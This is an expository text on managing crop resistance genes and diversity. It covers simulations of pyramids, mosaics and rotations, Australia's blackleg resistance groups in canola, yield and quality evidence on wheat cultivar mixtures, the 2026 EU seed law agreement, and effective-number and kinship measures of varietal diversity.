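A race virulent on both genes can infect every plant under all four strategies. The strategies differ in how long such a race takes to emerge and how much disease crops suffer before and after it does. In a mosaic, race 1 can multiply in the 50 fields it can infect until a mutant also gains virulence on R2. In a rotation, race 1 has to survive a year without any plant it can infect. Against a pyramid, a fungus with neither virulence has to gain both before it can infect any plant.

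The oat plan assigned different resistance genes to different regions, but it would have acted on the rust as a rotation, because the fungus would have met a different set of genes every spring and autumn.

### British tables for neighbouring fields

The British tables of diversification groups applied the mosaic to individual farms. According to Mundt, they covered yellow rust and barley powdery mildew. If a farmer has an R1 wheat in one field and the common races are race 1 and race 2, an R2 wheat is a good choice for the next field because neither race can spread between the fields. If a race virulent on both genes becomes common, the pair no longer provides this protection and the advisers have to change the table.

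Like Britain's disease ratings, the groups reflect only current races, so before 2025 a table of such groups could not have shown that KWS Dawsum and Champion both depended on Yr15.

### Simulating whole landscapes

A fair field test of the four strategies would take many districts and decades, so researchers mostly compare them by simulation. Rimbaud, Papaïx and colleagues (2018), in *Mosaics, mixtures, rotations or pyramiding*, modelled a cereal rust in a landscape 2 kilometres on each side, with about 150 fields. The epidemic began in fields of a susceptible cultivar, and the other fields had the two resistance genes in one of the four arrangements. Spores travelled 20 metres on average, and occasionally much farther. The rust reproduced only asexually, and no strain was virulent on either gene at the start.

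The researchers varied the layout, the mutation rate and the cost of virulence, and ran 180,000 simulations of 48 seasons each. The best strategy depended on the aim:

| Aim | Best strategy in the simulations |
|---|---|
| Make the genes last, when mutations are rare | pyramid |
| Keep out a race virulent on both genes, when mutations are frequent and virulence is very costly | mixture or mosaic |
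| Protect susceptible fields while the genes still work | all four equal |
| Limit disease after both genes have failed | rotation |
| Limit disease over all 48 seasons | pyramid, followed by rotation |

The pyramid never failed when one spore in 10 million gained virulence on a given gene. When one in 10,000 did, the pyramid lasted all 48 seasons in 30% of runs, while the other three strategies nearly always lost both genes within the first season.

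The ranking changed if each virulence also reduced the rust's ability to infect susceptible plants by 75%. With frequent mutations, a race virulent on both genes then became established in 49% of runs with pyramids and 41% with rotations, but only 11% with mosaics and 9% with mixtures. Where the genes are in separate plants, a race with one virulence can infect half the resistant plants and suffers only one of these reductions, so it often outcompetes the race with both. In a pyramid, only the race with both virulences can infect the resistant plants. But the evidence that virulence carries any such penalty is weak, so few real pathogens are likely to have one this large.

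The assumptions also favoured pyramids, because no virulent strain existed at the start and no farmer grew either gene singly nearby.

Resistance genes lasted longest when resistant cultivars covered either few fields or most of them. Virulent mutants seldom reached a resistant field when there were few, and the rust population was too small to produce many mutants when most fields were resistant. In the earlier boom-and-bust calculation, however, a larger resistant area always shortened a gene's life because virulent spores were present from the start. Growers can rarely be sure that such spores are absent, so planting a gene almost everywhere remains risky.

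Grouping the resistant fields together also made the genes last longer, because fewer mutants reached those fields from susceptible ones. However, the susceptible fields then had more disease. Grouping would suit a breeder trying to preserve a gene, but growers of a susceptible variety would want the resistant fields scattered.

### How far the pathogen travels

The effect of layout depends on how far the pathogen spreads. If most spores travelled several kilometres instead of 20 metres, grouping fields within such a small landscape would make little difference. Rimbaud and colleagues discuss another model, by Djidjou-Demasse, Moury and Fabre, in which mosaics controlled plant viruses at least as well as pyramids. Mosaics did better than pyramids mostly when there were three or more genes and the virus moved easily between fields. That model began with every virulent strain present, which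 removes the pyramid's main advantage.

Rotation depends even more on dispersal. In the simulations, every resistant field changed cultivar in the same year, so a strain adapted to the previous year's cultivar had no fields of it left to infect. In practice, farmers change at different times, and the old cultivar may still be growing in a neighbouring field. A rotation against a wind-borne disease therefore works best if neighbours coordinate it. Rimbaud and colleagues suggest rotating different pyramids, provided that no pathogen has already overcome their genes. They also expect a combination of mosaic and rotation to help, citing *Epidemiological and evolutionary management of plant resistance* (Fabre, Rousseau and colleagues, 2015).

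Few experiments are available to compare with the models. *Pyramiding, alternating or mixing* reports a three-year study of two resistance genes against root-knot nematodes, microscopic worms that attack plant roots. Pyramiding the genes worked best, followed by alternating them, mixing them, and using a single gene repeatedly. Nematodes hardly move between fields, so when a grower switches genes, most of the nematodes in the soil are exposed to the new one. Alternation might work less well against a rust, whose spores blow between fields.

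### The collapse of canola resistance in Australia

The best-documented case of rotating resistance genes on farms is the control of blackleg in canola (oilseed rape). The fungus *Leptosphaeria maculans* rots the base of the stem, survives in the stubble after harvest and mates there. Nearly all its wind-borne spores come from the previous year's stubble, so a farmer can influence what they land on by choosing where to sow.

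Before 2000, farmers on South Australia's Eyre Peninsula grew canola with partial resistance to blackleg and lost some yield to the disease. In 2000 they gained access to Surpass 400, whose resistance came from a wild relative, *Brassica rapa* subspecies *sylvestris*. *Breakdown of a Brassica rapa subsp. sylvestris Single Dominant Blackleg Resistance Gene* (Li, Sivasithamparam and Barbetti, 2003) attributes the resistance to one gene, but *Rotation of blackleg resistance sources to minimise disease severity in canola* (Marcroft, Van de Wouw and colleagues, 2011) lists two, Rlm1 and RlmS.

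The new canola was almost immune, yields rose and most farmers on the peninsula switched to it. In 2003 they lost up to 90% of their yield, and seed companies withdrew the cultivars. Western Australia was also exposed. SeedQuest reports that 68% of 64 canola samples surveyed there that year were Surpass 501TT, which had the same resistance.

Small trial plots then showed how the fungus responded when farmers stopped growing these cultivars. From 2004 to 2009, researchers grew Surpass 501TT beside ATR-Beacon, a cultivar with other resistance genes, in seven South Australian districts. They cut through the stem bases and estimated how much of each was discoloured. The figures below are averages for the districts with data that year:

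| | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra discolouration in Surpass 501TT (percentage points) | 40 | 19 | −5 | 2 | 0 | 35 |

By 2006 the RlmS resistance, which had failed earlier, was working about as well as ATR-Beacon's. In 2008 farmers again sowed large areas of cultivars with RlmS, and by the next year the virulent strains had regained their advantage. These strains had become rare, as virulent strains of rice blast did in Niigata, but had not disappeared. The trial compared only one cultivar of each kind, but the virulent strains' recovery after farmers replanted the gene is hard to explain any other way.

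Marcroft and colleagues tested rotation at three sites in Victoria. At each site they sowed four half-hectare plots, each with one of four cultivars with different resistance. The next year they sowed rows of each cultivar into the stubble of all four. On average, the three canola cultivars survived better in the stubble of a different cultivar than in their own, and the difference was significant in more than half the comparisons. The fourth cultivar, a mustard, had little disease in a related pot test wherever it grew. The researchers advised farmers to change the source of resistance every two years and keep the new crop more than 500 metres from the old stubble.

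### Resistance groups for canola growers

Growers can follow this advice only if they know which genes a cultivar has. Australia's Grains Research and Development Corporation (GRDC), a public body partly funded by a levy on grain growers, pays researchers to identify them. Each cultivar gets one or more letters for its major genes (A, B, C, D, F, H or S). Every year, researchers grow representative cultivars from each group across the canola regions to see which groups are still resistant. Unlike the British tables, the letters show which cultivars share a gene even before that gene fails.

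The trials can also give early warning. In 2011, monitoring showed a high risk that the cultivar Hyola50 would lose its resistance on the lower Eyre Peninsula, but not elsewhere. Van de Wouw, Marcroft and colleagues (2014) report in *Breakdown of resistance to the fungal disease, blackleg, is averted* that commercial crops escaped the breakdown.

GRDC's *Blackleg Management Guide* (2025) recommends changing to a cultivar from a different resistance group if blackleg levels are high or increasing despite other precautions and the farmer has sown the same group within two kilometres for three or more years. If the current cultivar has several group letters, its replacement should have at least one new letter whose resistance is still effective in the region.

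The system's effect is hard to judge. In GRDC's *Mitigating the Impact of Blackleg in Canola*, Steve Marcroft credits the research programme with preventing catastrophic outbreaks since 2012, while Australia's canola area grew by 30%. But Marcroft works on the programme, and growers also had better fungicides and partial resistance to rely on.

The system has not stopped the genes from failing. Ware reports in *Blackleg management on the Eyre Peninsula* that groups A, B and C were ineffective across Australia's canola regions in 2025 and that D and F were declining. Group H was the most reliable remaining group. Of the 63 cultivars in GRDC's 2025 list, 36 have only genes from A, B or C. Farmers who grow these cultivars depend on partial resistance, which is also slowly weakening in widely grown cultivars.

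Combining genes does not always solve the problem either. *Breeding and management of major resistance genes to stem canker/blackleg* describes French canola with two resistance genes, Rlm3 and Rlm7, that the fungus could overcome with a single mutation, whereas the usual calculation for pyramids assumes that it needs two.

### Who pays when a gene fails

Each farmer gains by sowing a variety with the best resistance gene available, but every farmer who relies on that gene loses when it fails. Economists call this a collective action problem. Suppose 200 farmers in a district each grow 100 hectares of canola, and the newest gene earns them an extra $100 per hectare a year until it fails. If all of them use it, it lasts three years. A farmer who sows a variety without it gives up $30,000 over that time. If that delays the failure by one month, the other 199 farmers together gain about $166,000,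 but the farmer who held back gets none of it. Even a six-day delay would earn the others more than $30,000. This example leaves out crop losses in the year the gene fails, which would make restraint more valuable still.

Breeders face the same incentive, because a company that leaves out the best gene will lose sales to one that includes it. In Canada, 73 of 95 registered canola cultivars resist clubroot, a root disease, and most of them appear to rely on one gene from the European cultivar Mendel. According to *Optimizing Clubroot Management and the Role of Canola Cultivar Mixtures*, the first resistant cultivar came out in 2009, and the pathogen overcame the resistance within four years. Companies then released cultivars with newer resistance but kept its genetic basis secret, so a farmer who switches from one of these cultivars to another cannot be sure of changing the resistance gene.

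The incentive to refrain from using a resistance gene also depends on how far the pathogen travels. Much of the blackleg risk comes from stubble within 500 metres, often on the same farm, so a farmer who changes resistance group gets much of the benefit. Under the oat plan, a breeder in Texas would have had to give up good genes largely to protect growers' crops in Iowa and Manitoba, and rely on northern breeders to do the same.

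Public bodies that control the seed can change these incentives. Niigata did this when it replaced the resistant lines in its rice across the whole prefecture at once, but GRDC can only advise growers. Twelve cultivars on its 2025 list have group H resistance, and these now offer most canola growers the strongest protection. If most growers choose group H at the same time, the fungus will face the same kind of pressure as it did from Surpass 400.

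## What mixtures yield and why most growers still sow one variety

Canola growers who follow GRDC's advice change their cultivar every few years but still sow one at a time. Most wheat and barley growers also sow a single variety, although a mixture usually yields slightly more than its components would in separate fields. The gain is so small that a modest price discount for mixed grain can cancel it, which largely explains why most growers still sow one variety.

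### The average gain

Researchers usually report the gain as overyielding, the percentage by which a mixture's yield exceeds the weighted mean yield of its component varieties grown alone. If one variety yields 8 tonnes per hectare alone and another yields 7, an equal mixture should yield 7.5. A mixture that yields 7.8 tonnes overyields by 4%.

Pooled results from 103 publications on twelve crops, with 2,539 comparisons between mixtures and pure stands, give an average of 3.8%. The crops differ widely:

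| Crop | Average overyielding |
|---|---|
| Rice | 16.1% |
| Maize | 8.5% |
| Wheat | 4.1% |
| Barley | 0.9% |
| Sorghum | no increase |

The mixture yielded more than expected in 65% of the comparisons, and about one in three showed no gain or a loss. Individual results ranged from a loss of 44% to a gain of 139%. Gains were larger in warm, wet places near the equator, where mixtures also reduced disease more. Rice mixtures halved blast on average, which probably explains part of rice's larger yield gain. Denser planting may also have contributed in some trials, as it probably did in Yunnan.

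In wheat, Borg and colleagues (2018) pooled 120 studies and found that mixtures raised yield by an average of 3.5%, and by 6.2% where disease was common. In Denmark, the main wheat disease is Septoria tritici blotch, which mixing usually reduces by only 10–15%. Kristoffersen and colleagues (2020) analysed 406 Danish winter wheat trials from 19 years and found that mixtures yielded 1.4% more than their components on average, and 2.4% more in trials without fungicide. Farmers who spray gain less from mixing because fungicide already provides much of the protection that a mixture offers.

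The mixture may let that farmer spray less. In 66% of the cases that the Danish researchers examined, leaving out one fungicide treatment did not significantly reduce net yield. Some single varieties could probably also do without a treatment, so the same figure for them would be a useful comparison. In 105 Danish trials from 2021 and 2022, mixtures yielded an extra 140 kilograms per hectare. After paying slightly more for seed, growers gained €40–50 per hectare, depending on the grain price. At €200 a tonne the extra grain would be worth only €28, so savings on fungicide probably make up much of the difference.

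Disease control accounts for only part of the gain. In the pooled trials, mixtures had 7.2% more leaf area than pure stands and produced 4.3% more per unit of water used. Varieties with different roots may draw water and nitrogen from different depths or at different times, though few researchers have tested this directly. In a four-season Chinese study, wheat mixtures produced larger grains than expected in hot, dry years. Mixtures also tend to lodge less.

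### Publication bias

Mundt warned that researchers are less likely to publish trials in which mixtures failed, which could inflate all these averages. The usual check is a funnel plot, which plots each trial's result against its precision. Small, imprecise trials should scatter evenly on both sides of the average. If researchers have not published the disappointing ones, fewer will appear below the average than above it.

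The plot for the twelve crops showed no significant asymmetry. But this check depends on knowing how precise each result is, and few of the publications reported standard deviations. The analysts had to weight the trials by their number of field plots instead, which is a rougher measure of precision.

Official variety trials are less likely to leave out poor results. Denmark's national trials, for example, have included a reference mixture every year since 1995, regardless of how it performed the year before. The Danish average gain of 1.4% is well below the 4.1% for wheat in the pooled publications. Fungicide and the type of disease could account for the difference, but publication bias may contribute too. For a wheat grower in northern Europe who sprays fungicide, a gain of 1–2% seems more realistic than 4%.

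### The average component and the best one

A farmer who could simply sow the best variety needs a different comparison. Suppose the poorer of two varieties yields a share d less than the better one, and an equal mixture overyields by a share g. The mixture beats the better variety only if

(1 + g)(1 − d/2) > 1, which means d < 2g ÷ (1 + g)

A mixture can yield more than the average of its components and still yield less than the best one. If an equal mixture of two varieties overyields by 3.5%, it matches or beats the better variety only when the poorer one yields no more than 6.8% less. If it overyields by 1.4%, that limit falls to 2.8%.

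A trial in Bangladesh shows the difference under severe disease. Wheat blast, caused by a form of the rice blast fungus, appeared there in 2016, its first outbreak outside the Americas. A year later breeders released a resistant wheat, BARI Gom 33, but there is still not enough seed for every farmer who wants it. *Mix and manage* (Krupnik, Harun-Or-Rashid and colleagues, 2024) tested whether farmers could stretch the supply by mixing in the moderately susceptible Gom 30 or the very susceptible Gom 26.

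They grew the three varieties and seven mixtures for three seasons. Every week for six weeks they infected border rows around the plots, and they ran misting sprinklers to keep the crop damp. The table gives average yields without fungicide for the pure stands and four of the mixtures. The expected yields follow from the pure stands and the proportions of seed:

| | Yield (kg/ha) | Expected yield (kg/ha) | Compared with expected | Compared with best component |
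|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gom 33 alone | 2,822 | | | |
| 67% Gom 33, 33% Gom 30 | 2,630 | 2,600 | +1% | −7% |
| 33% Gom 33, 67% Gom 30 | 2,497 | 2,380 | +5% | −12% |
| Gom 30 alone | 2,155 | | | |
| 33% Gom 33, 67% Gom 26 | 1,890 | 1,840 | +3% | −33% |
| 33% Gom 30, 67% Gom 26 | 1,662 | 1,620 | +3% | −23% |
| Gom 26 alone | 1,357 | | | |

All four mixtures yielded slightly more than the mean of their components, and none matched the best component, Gom 33. Gom 33 yielded 2,822 kilograms and the best mixture 2,630, a difference that was not statistically significant. But each plot measured less than four square metres, so the trial could easily have failed to detect a real difference of 7%.

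The seven mixtures gained only 2% on average, less than Borg's analysis would suggest under such heavy disease. Krupnik and colleagues think the misting may have spread spores evenly over every plot, which would have weakened dilution. The share of heads with blast was still 25% lower than expected in the mixture with two-thirds Gom 33. Mixing tended to increase a second disease, Bipolaris leaf blight.

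The researchers recommend Gom 33 alone for farmers who can get enough seed, and a mixture with Gom 30 for those who cannot. For the second group, the mean is the right comparison, because a farmer with enough Gom 33 seed for a third of a hectare could sow it separately and plant the rest with Gom 30. That hectare should yield about 2,380 kilograms. The same seed sown as a mixture yielded 2,497 kilograms. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that mixing reduced the yield.

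The mean is also a fair comparison for farmers who don't know which variety will do best, as in the Danish barley trials of 1983. Kristoffersen's group found that wheat mixtures also outyielded a more demanding standard, the average of the four varieties Danish farmers grew most each year. In the 2022/23 season, three of the ten highest-yielding entries in the Danish national trials were mixtures. A farmer who picked well among the other seven, which were single varieties, would have done about as well without mixing.

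### Steadier yields

Many advocates of mixtures value steady yields more than high ones. Some steadying follows from averaging alone. If the yield of each of n varieties varies from year to year with standard deviation s, and any two varieties have a correlation ρ, an equal mixture that yields the mean of its components has a standard deviation of

s × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ)

If four varieties each vary in yield by 10% from year to year, their mixture varies by 6.3% when their good and bad years hardly coincide (ρ = 0.2) and by 9.2% when they mostly coincide (ρ = 0.8). The second case is probably closer to reality, because a drought hurts every wheat in the district. Growing the four varieties in separate fields would steady a farm's total harvest just as much. A mixture can do better only because healthy plants can fill the space left by weak neighbours.

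In the pooled trials, yields varied less from year to year as the number of varieties rose, but the effect was very small. The number of varieties explained only 1.3% of the differences in variability, and even that overstates the effect. It is based on the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, which can fall simply because the average yield is higher. With a measure that corrects for this, the figure fell to 0.5%, and adding varieties did not make yields steadier from one site to another.

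This doesn't rule out a larger benefit in a year when one variety's resistance fails. Such years are rare, and a trial of two or three seasons will usually miss them.

### How to choose the components

Each variety in a mixture usually has to be good enough to grow alone. Farmers and seed merchants seldom combine more than four, according to Mundt. Denmark's approval criteria for commercial wheat mixtures, as they stood in 2023, put numbers on what counts as compatible:

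| Feature | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Number of varieties | three or four, in equal parts by weight |
| Height | no more than 20 cm apart |
| Ripening | no more than five days apart |
| Yield of each variety | at least 95% of the national reference mixture over five years, or 97% if the mixture includes a new variety |
| Disease in the mixture | below a limit for each of four diseases, based on the five most widely grown varieties |

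Seed companies entered eleven mixtures for testing in 2022/23, and four failed at least one requirement. The yield rule makes sense because overyielding is small, and a variety 10% behind the others would lower the mixture's yield by more than mixing could raise it. The limits on height and ripening may be stricter than necessary. In the wheat trials near Paris, varieties that differed in height, earliness and yield potential did no worse in mixtures than in pure stands.

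Farmers who mix their own seed choose varieties for much the same features, depending on local needs. Farmers Weekly's *Can wheat blends raise yields and cut disease control costs?* describes how the British farmer Angus Gowthorpe replaced a three-year-old blend after one of its varieties, Diego, began to fail on other farms. For autumn 2018 he chose Gravity, Shabras, Crispin and Kerrin. He wanted fairly early varieties because his unploughed land holds moisture, which delays ripening by about a week. He also wanted resistance to orange wheat blossom midge so he could avoid insecticide, and three of the four had it.

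These rules help farmers avoid bad combinations but do little to identify the best ones. Twenty varieties can form 1,140 different mixtures of three, far more than anyone can test. Breeders can shorten the search by estimating each variety's general mixing ability, which is its average performance across many partners. A German wheat trial summarised by Pulse Brain, an online research index, included this measure. Researchers grew 94 mixtures made from 46 inbred lines and 12 hybrids, which could have formed 1,653 pairs, at three locations for two seasons under contrasting levels of management. Breeders have so far selected wheat almost entirely for how it performs when grown as a single variety, so they may be discarding lines that would do well in mixtures.

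### Ripening and harvest

Farmers worry most about uneven growth. A combine harvester cuts the whole field in one pass, so if one variety ripens ten days late, the farmer must either harvest some damp grain and pay to dry it, or wait while the earlier variety sheds grain or starts to sprout. Farmers also have to time sprays to a particular stage of growth, which is harder when plants reach it on different days.

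Wheat and barley growers can mostly avoid uneven ripening through their choice of varieties, because breeders offer many that ripen within a few days of each other. Mundt concluded that people had often overestimated the practical difficulties of mixtures. Uneven ripening matters more where the best partner for disease control ripens earlier or later than the other variety, as with the two rices in Yunnan.

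### What millers and maltsters want

Buyers are harder to satisfy with mixed grain. Millers and maltsters can judge fairly well from a variety's name how the grain will behave before anyone has tested the load, but they can't do this with a mixture unless somebody has already tested that particular combination.

Even a small discount on mixed grain can remove the financial reason to mix varieties. Suppose a farmer harvests 8 tonnes per hectare and sells it at €200 a tonne. If mixing raises the yield by 3.5%, a discount of about €7 a tonne cancels the gain. If it raises the yield by 1.4%, a discount of less than €3 is enough. Savings on fungicide would let the farmer absorb a somewhat larger discount, but a farmer who loses the extra payment for bread wheat could still end up worse off.

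The concern about quality itself has some support. *Cultivar mixtures stabilize wheat baking quality rather than improve it* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers grew eight Swiss wheats alone, in all 28 possible pairs and all together, across eight combinations of site and year. Mixing had a negative effect on most measures of flour quality. This was because the varieties produced different grain when they grew among others, not because poorer varieties had crowded out better ones.

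However, the flour from mixtures varied less with the weather. A mill that wants the same dough every week might value that, but a farmer whose load just misses the bread grade would not. The worth of this consistency therefore depends largely on how far a mixture's average quality is above the buyer's minimum.

Mixing seems to do little harm to protein content, which often decides the price of bread wheat. In the pooled trials, protein content was about 0.5% higher in mixtures, which would raise a grain with 12% protein to only 12.06%. One study, however, found lower Hagberg falling numbers in mixtures than in the average of their components. This test times a plunger as it sinks through a hot paste of flour and water, and it sinks faster when an enzyme from sprouted grain thins the paste. A small amount of sprouted grain can thin the whole paste, so one variety that sprouts easily may spoil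 a batch.

Feed buyers, who take most Danish wheat, are less demanding. People in Bangladesh commonly mix different wheats before milling, so Krupnik and colleagues expect no difficulty in selling mixed grain there. East German maltsters accepted mixtures of well-matched barleys. Danish authorities took a similar approach when they approved the country's first bread wheat mixture for the 2023/24 season, which combines three varieties that each already had approval for bread.

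### Variety rights and the test for uniformity

The law favours uniformity earlier, when a breeder brings a new plant to market. In the European Union, suppliers must register a variety and have its seed certified before they can sell it, according to the European Parliament's *Production and marketing of plant reproductive material*. Registration normally requires official tests of distinctness, uniformity and stability (DUS tests), the qualities that define a cultivar.

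Plant variety rights depend on the same three tests. These rights give the breeder control over seed sales for a fixed period, and the royalties pay for further breeding. Uniformity makes the rights enforceable, because a breeder can prove copying only if the variety has a fixed description. A deliberately varied crop would be hard to register, protect and earn money from.

Mixtures of registered varieties avoid most of this problem, since each component has already passed the tests. Ownership still influences which varieties are mixed. Danish seed companies usually mix varieties from their own range, presumably to avoid negotiating royalties with a competitor, so they may miss a better source of rust resistance that another company owns. They could also make better use of their own varieties by checking which resistance genes each one has.

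In most countries, official performance tests compare varieties grown alone, so a variety that yields 2% less on its own but improves every mixture that includes it would look inferior.

### Heterogeneous material and the new EU seed law

Some breeders want more diversity than a mixture of four varieties can provide. They cross many parents and let the offspring grow together as a population. Nearly every plant in it is genetically different, so no such population could pass a uniformity test.

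The EU's organic farming regulation created a separate route for these crops under the name organic heterogeneous material. Suppliers notify the authorities and describe the material but do not have to register it as a variety. This helps breeders of populations, but the category excludes mixtures of varieties, so a blend of four standard wheats sold to farmers still falls under the ordinary seed rules.

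The ordinary rules are close to being replaced. In July 2023 the European Commission proposed replacing ten directives, the oldest from 1966, with a single regulation. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Regulation on the production and marketing of plant reproductive material* (2026). Food Ingredients First's *Organic farmers fear patents will undermine biodiversity wins in new seed law* reports that organic heterogeneous material stays under the organic regulation.

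The agreement changes more for two other groups of plants. Conservation varieties, which suppliers keep in use to preserve genetic diversity, can be less uniform than ordinary ones. Until now, suppliers could sell them only in small quantities and in their region of origin. ARCHE NOAH, an Austrian seed conservation association, welcomes the end of both limits in its press release *EU seed law* (2026). According to Meshaka's *Controversial 'seeds' regulation set for adoption* (2026), a new category of locally adapted varieties will not need official DUS tests. ARCHE NOAH adds that new diverse varieties of cereals will be eligible, as well as fruit and vegetables, despite resistance from some negotiators.

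New varieties of field crops must still pass a test of their value to farmers. ARCHE NOAH complains that officials will keep using pesticides and synthetic fertiliser in these tests. Fungicide hides much of the difference in disease between resistant and susceptible varieties. The trade association Euroseeds (2026) welcomed the agreement for preserving registration, quality requirements and traceability.

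Farmers will be able to exchange small amounts of seed locally without payment, but not seed of varieties under plant variety rights. A farmer therefore could not use this rule to give a neighbour a home-made blend of modern protected wheats.

Parliament's agriculture committee approved the text on 29 June 2026, and the member states' representatives approved it on 8 July. In August, Meshaka expected the full Parliament to hold its final vote in September or October. The regulation will apply four years after it enters into force, so even on that timetable farmers would not see its effects before late 2030.

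### Seed supply and advice

A seed company that sells a mixture has to grow and certify each variety separately, then blend the lots in the right proportions. If the seed crop of one variety fails, the company cannot sell the mixture as approved, even if it has plenty of the other varieties. It also has to estimate demand for each variety, both alone and in every mixture. These costs seem modest, since Danish farmers pay only slightly more for mixed seed. Farmers can also mix seed themselves with a shovel on a clean floor.

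When farmers save seed from a mixture, the variety that produced the most grain makes up a larger share of next year's seed, whether or not it has the resistance they need. Buying or blending fresh seed restores the proportions but adds to the cost.

Advice may be a bigger obstacle to mixtures than seed. Most farmers choose from lists that rank varieties by their yield in pure stand. A mixture that nobody has entered in the trials is not ranked, however good it is, so an adviser who recommends it has no official figures to cite. Part of the problem is that trials can include every promising variety but only a few of the possible mixtures.

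Denmark avoided this problem by testing commercial mixtures in its national trials, so farmers there can compare a mixture's yield, quality and disease levels with those of the alternatives before buying.

### Where farmers grow wheat mixtures

Few governments count mixtures separately, so adoption figures exist for only a handful of places. Wheat growers in Washington and Oregon were already using mixtures around 2000, but the more recent figures come from elsewhere:

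| Place | Crop | Period | Share of area in mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas | winter wheat | 2013–2022 average | 11% |
| France | bread wheat | 2017 | 4.8% |
| France | bread wheat | 2020 | 12.2% |
| Denmark | winter wheat | 2014–2019 | 1–2% |
| Denmark | winter wheat | 2023 | about 40% |

The French figures cover bread wheat, a species that farmers also sell in large amounts for feed and export, so they do not show that millers have dropped their objections. Kansas is only one state, so its share cannot represent all American wheat.

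Denmark's 40% amounts to nearly 200,000 hectares. The estimate comes from sales of certified seed, which farmers use on about 90% of the wheat area, so it misses most blends they make themselves. For three seasons up to 2023, mixtures as a group covered more land than any single variety.

Danish farmers presumably already grew most of their wheat for feed when mixtures covered only 1–2% of the area, so undemanding buyers alone cannot explain the rise in their use. The main changes were that farmers could buy approved mixtures ready-made and see official results for them. Barley mixtures never became nearly as popular in Denmark, so it is too early to tell whether wheat growers will keep sowing mixtures if a single variety with strong new resistance appears.

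## Measuring the diversity of crops as planted

The area Danish farmers sow with mixtures does not measure how diverse their crops are, because different mixtures can share varieties and different varieties can share resistance genes. The 20 varieties in Denmark's approved spring barley mixtures for 1997 had mildew resistance from only six groups, according to Wolfe's collection of case studies.

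Counting the varieties on an official list is misleading for the same reason, and because many listed varieties are grown on very little land. Researchers therefore also measure how much land each variety covers and how closely the varieties are related. These measures can give very different results for the same crop.

### The effective number of varieties

The simplest correction takes account of area. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the varieties' shares of the planted area, then

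effective number of varieties = 1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Chai, Pardey and Silverstein explain an effective number in *Scientific Selection* (2022) as the number of equally common varieties that would be as diverse as the real crop. Suppose varieties A, B and C cover 50%, 30% and 20% of a district. The squares of these shares add up to 0.38, and dividing 1 by 0.38 gives 2.6 effective varieties. If A covered 98% and the others 1% each, the effective number would be 1.04, although a simple count would still give three.

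The sum of the squares is the chance that two plants picked at random belong to the same variety. It is also the chance that a spore lands on the variety it came from, if spores scatter at random over the district.

The same formula works for resistance genes. If A and B rely on the same gene, they count as one resistance type, covering 80% of the area. C is another, with 20%, so the effective number of resistance types is 1 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04), or about 1.5. In British wheat, ten varieties cover 75% of the area and the top three about a third, so there could be around 15 effective varieties. But more than half the area was at risk when Yr15 failed. If all the varieties on that land relied on Yr15, there were fewer than four effective resistance types, however diverse the rest of the crop was.

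Researchers also apply effective numbers to whole crop species. In *Adaptation through diversification*, Ignoto, Wu and colleagues (2025) calculated the effective number of crops in American counties with a version of the formula that gives rare crops more weight. Maize and soybeans lost less yield to extreme heat in counties with a higher effective number of crops, mainly where farmers relied on rain.

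### Kinship from pedigrees

Varieties with different names may be close relatives. The usual measure of relatedness is the coefficient of parentage, the chance that a gene picked at random is a copy of the same ancestral gene in both varieties. It is 1 for a variety compared with itself, 0.5 for two pure lines from the same cross, 0.25 for two that share one parent and 0 for unrelated varieties.

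To apply it to a planted crop, researchers multiply the coefficient for each pair of varieties by both varieties' area shares and add up the results:

average kinship = sum of sᵢ × sⱼ × COPᵢⱼ over all pairs, including each variety with itself

If all the varieties are unrelated, this is just the sum of squared shares. If A and B come from the same cross, the pair adds 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, which raises the total from 0.38 to 0.53. One divided by 0.53 is 1.9, so the same district has four different scores:

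| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Number of varieties | 3 |
| Effective varieties by area | 2.6 |
| Effective varieties by area and kinship | 1.9 |
| Effective resistance types | 1.5 |

However, kinship is a poor measure of diversity in resistance. The four lines in Niigata's rice multiline are nearly identical, so by kinship they count as little more than one variety. But each has a different blast resistance gene, and with shares of 10%, 20%, 35% and 35% they count as 3.4 effective resistance types. Conversely, breeders can cross the yellow rust resistance gene Yr15 into two unrelated wheats, which then share a weakness to any strain of the rust that overcomes the gene.

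The calculation also assumes that the oldest known ancestors were unrelated and that a variety gets exactly half its genes from each parent, although breeders select some genes over others. The resulting errors seem tolerable for wheat. Chai and colleagues cite a comparison of 454 varieties in which kinship estimated from pedigrees agreed well with kinship measured from DNA. *A large-scale pedigree resource of wheat reveals evidence for adaptation and selection*, which reported the comparison, includes a public database of 2,657 wheats from 38 countries.

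### A century of British and American wheat

Srinivasan, Thirtle and Palladino, in *Winter wheat in England and Wales, 1923–1995*, calculated average kinship for every year of that period and showed how much of it came from unequal areas alone. Their figures imply these effective numbers:

| Year | Effective varieties by area | Effective varieties by area and kinship |
|---|---|---|
| 1923 | 6.1 | 4.0 |
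| 1944 | 14.6 | 6.3 |
| 1959 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 1970 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| 1988 | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| 1995 | 6.8 | 3.5 |

The collapse in diversity in the 1950s was due to one French variety, Cappelle Desprez, which covered more than half the wheat area from 1957 to 1967. Plant breeders offered other wheats, but farmers chose this one. Between 1988 and 1995, the area was spread among varieties about as evenly as before, but the varieties were more closely related, so a measure of diversity that includes kinship fell by more than a third.

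Srinivasan and colleagues found no sign that plant variety rights, which Britain introduced in 1964, had reduced diversity. Farmers did start to replace varieties much faster, and the average age of the wheat varieties in their fields fell from about 14 years in the 1940s to four in the 1990s. But breeders made the new varieties largely by recombining the same pool of parents, so pathogens may have encountered many of the same genes in them.

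Diversity measured by kinship can rise while a crop loses some of its ancestry. Among Russian durum varieties released between 1929 and 2004, it rose even though the number of original Russian ancestors fell by 20%, according to *Development, results and prospects of the spring durum wheat breeding in Russia*.

American wheat became more diverse by nearly every measure that Chai and colleagues tried. Five varieties covered 88% of the wheat area in 1919, while the top five covered 34% in 1964. The number of major varieties rose from 33 in 1919 to 186 in 2019, and their average age fell from 36 years to nine. Diversity also rose when the researchers accounted for how closely the varieties were related.

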